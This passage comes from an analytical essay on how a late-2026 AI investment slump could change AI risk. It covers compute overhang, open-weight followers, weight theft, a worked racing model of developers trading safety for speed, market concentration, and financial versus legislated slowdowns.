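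Fibre lasted for decades, and its owners could increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at either end. AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years because heavy use wears them out and newer chips are better. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* attributes this argument to Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University. He doubts that cheap three-year-old chips would help newcomers, because the large companies could afford the latest ones.

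Suppose a bust leaves $100 billion worth of chips idle, a tenth of those remaining fail or disappear each year, and a dollar buys 40% more computing each year. The table shows how much money the idle chips could save a later buyer. The rates are illustrative, and idle chips may last longer than busy ones.

| Time idle | Chips still working | Cost of buying the same computing new |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $100 billion |
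| 1 year | 90% | $64 billion |
| 3 years | 73% | $27 billion |
| 5 years | 59% | $11 billion |

The overhang from chips is therefore largest after a short bust, which delays AI least. A large stock of idle chips may never build up, because owners would rather rent them out cheaply than earn nothing. Developers that still had money could then use them for training during the slump, which would reduce the slowdown.

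Buildings and power connections last longer than chips, which makes them a closer match for the fibre of the 1990s. The Bulletin quotes Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, who expects long-distance transmission lines to remain useful after a bust and thinks other customers could use the new power plants. A shortage of sites with power was also a major bottleneck for the hyperscalers in late 2026. If companies finished their sites during a slump and filled them with new chips afterwards, computing capacity could grow unusually fast for a year or two.

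Better methods can also accumulate. Suppose a developer stops training for two years while methods become three times as efficient each year. Its next training run would have nine times the effective compute of its last, even on the same chips. If it also had five times as much computing power, the increase would be 45-fold. A jump like that is more dangerous than the same progress in small steps, because developers and regulators learn from the failures of each generation of models. A developer that kept training on its old chips during the slump would get the ninefold gain gradually, so the jump should be smaller if a lack of money only limits training instead of stopping it.

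### If the lead passes to another developer

The danger could increase if a failed developer's researchers and data centres went to less careful rivals, but it is hard to say which developers are less careful. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful and argues that a responsible company at the frontier can raise standards elsewhere. But Nolan reports that days before Anthropic's listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab, and that several prominent safety researchers had left it in the preceding months. People who trust Anthropic most have less reason to worry about the money problems of late 2026, because OpenAI depends much more on new investment.

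Developers can't withdraw open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and these models are only about four months behind the leading closed ones. Many come from China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says China is less exposed to a crash because its companies focus more on using AI in industry than on frontier models.

Suppose the leading developer would reach a dangerous capability 12 months from now and an open-weight developer four months later. Governments and software companies could use the gap to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerabilities that the leader's model finds. The table shows what happens if a lack of money delays the leader by six months but doesn't delay the open-weight developer.

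| | Leader reaches the capability | Open-weight developer reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Month 12 | Month 16 |
| Leader slows, follower progresses independently | Month 18 | Month 16 |
| Leader slows, follower depends on the leader | Month 18 | Month 22 |

If the follower progresses independently, the slowdown removes the four-month warning without delaying the open-weight model. If the follower depends on copying the leader, the open-weight model arrives six months later. Real followers are probably somewhere in between, so a slowdown that affects only one or two leaders may shorten the warning more than it delays the danger.

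A developer could also lose its lead through theft. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from American companies. Anthropic has been spending heavily to prevent this. Mathur reports that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and moved its most sensitive models to restricted computers. A developer that could not afford this work might slow down and still have its model stolen, which would give rivals a model as good as its own.

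### Fewer competitors in the race

A slump that removed some developers might lead the others to hurry less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is:

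score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The enmity e runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little from cutting safety. When μ is small, cutting safety can easily win it. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium is:

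s = μ ÷ (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams, and s is 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both choose a safety level of 0.8. If one cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to that team, so it gains 0.008. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and a win would now carry an extra one-percentage-point chance of disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The team comes out ahead, and the other team has the same reason to cut. They stop when safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut are both 0.005 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

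With five teams, each has only a 20% chance of winning, so it loses less by making its own victory more dangerous. Safety then falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The table uses the paper's formulas to extend the example to lower enmity and to teams that know more.

| Chance of disaster when μ = 1 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
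|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team knows all of them | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In these examples, the danger falls when there are fewer teams or less enmity between them, and rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak will take large risks to win, and a leader that knows a rival is close will cut back on safety to stay ahead.

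In the model, a slump that reduced five developers to two and changed nothing else would lower the risk of disaster. But a slump could also change how hostile the companies are to each other. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers and shared projects partly because they build trust, whereas buying a failed rival's staff and chips may leave the survivors more hostile. If enmity rose from 0.5 to 1 as the number of teams fell from five to two, the chance of disaster would fall only from 60% to 50% in the no-information version of the model. The effect would also depend on which team ran short of money. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%. If the second team falls back and the lead grows to 0.6, the chance drops to 40%, but if the leader slips and its lead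 shrinks to 0.2, the chance rises to 80%.

More teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. If μ is large enough and no team knows any capabilities, every team chooses complete safety, so the number of teams makes no difference.

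The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race with one winner, while real developers release many models and can learn from accidents. It also leaves out money, and its teams can't make binding agreements. Outside inspectors could make an agreement to slow down enforceable, so the model's finding about knowledge is a poor argument against letting them inspect developers. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

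### Power in fewer hands

The racing model also treats every successful project as equally good for the public, but the last few developers left would have great power over customers, employees and perhaps governments. Founders already control the votes at several of them, so a few people could make many of the most important decisions. SpaceX could gain more influence because it also rents chips to competitors.

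Suppose the chance of disaster is 8% with five developers and 5% with two. If consolidation from five to two adds more than about a 3% chance that a successful developer seriously abuses its power, the public is no better off. In the earlier example, where the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 50%, the added chance of abuse would have to exceed 60% to cancel the benefit. Consolidation therefore looks much better to someone who thinks a race would very probably end in disaster than to someone who thinks the risk is small.

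Governments might find two companies easier to inspect than five. But they would have fewer alternatives if one refused to cooperate, especially if their armed forces or public services relied on its models.

### Financial and agreed slowdowns compared

Amodei's November essay proposed a law that would slow AI deliberately. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and regulators could block training as well as release. Amodei also wants to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. The table compares a slowdown under such a law with one caused by lack of money and with Anthropic's voluntary delay.

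| | Lack of money | Anthropic's delay | Law like Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to slow down | Developers that can't find another backer | Anthropic | All frontier developers the law covers |
| What triggers it | High interest rates, weak sales or investors' fears | The company's judgement of its safeguards | A failed risk assessment or test, or a fixed waiting period |
| Whether outsiders can check it | They can see total spending but rarely what the chips are doing | Mostly from what the company discloses | Evaluators inside the company could check |
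| When it ends | When money becomes available | When the company is satisfied, in January at the earliest | When regulators accept the safeguards or the wait is over |

A slowdown caused by lack of money has an advantage over one required by law, because Congress and the president don't have to approve it. A developer also can't secretly train a model on chips it can't afford. But it can move the chips it already has from serving customers or safety work to training, and investors would have no reason to object if they expected a better product.

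A law could also respond directly to danger, while investors respond to it only indirectly. Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the week of Anthropic's listing, partly because Nvidia's chief executive had resigned. That week's losses had nothing to do with whether any AI model was safe. A dangerous model that sells well could even attract more money, so funding might be easiest to find when caution is most needed.

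A shortage of American investment would not directly slow Chinese developers, and neither would an American law without a treaty. But the shortage could make it easier for American developers to agree to slow down. A company that can't afford its next training run gives up little by promising to postpone it. If governments turned that promise into law, it would still apply after investors returned.

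Investors could come back quickly. Hank Smith of Haverford Trust told NHPR in November that AI might stay out of favour with investors through 2027. Four days later, Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). By 3 December, less than a week into Anthropic's six-week delay, they had reached about $120.
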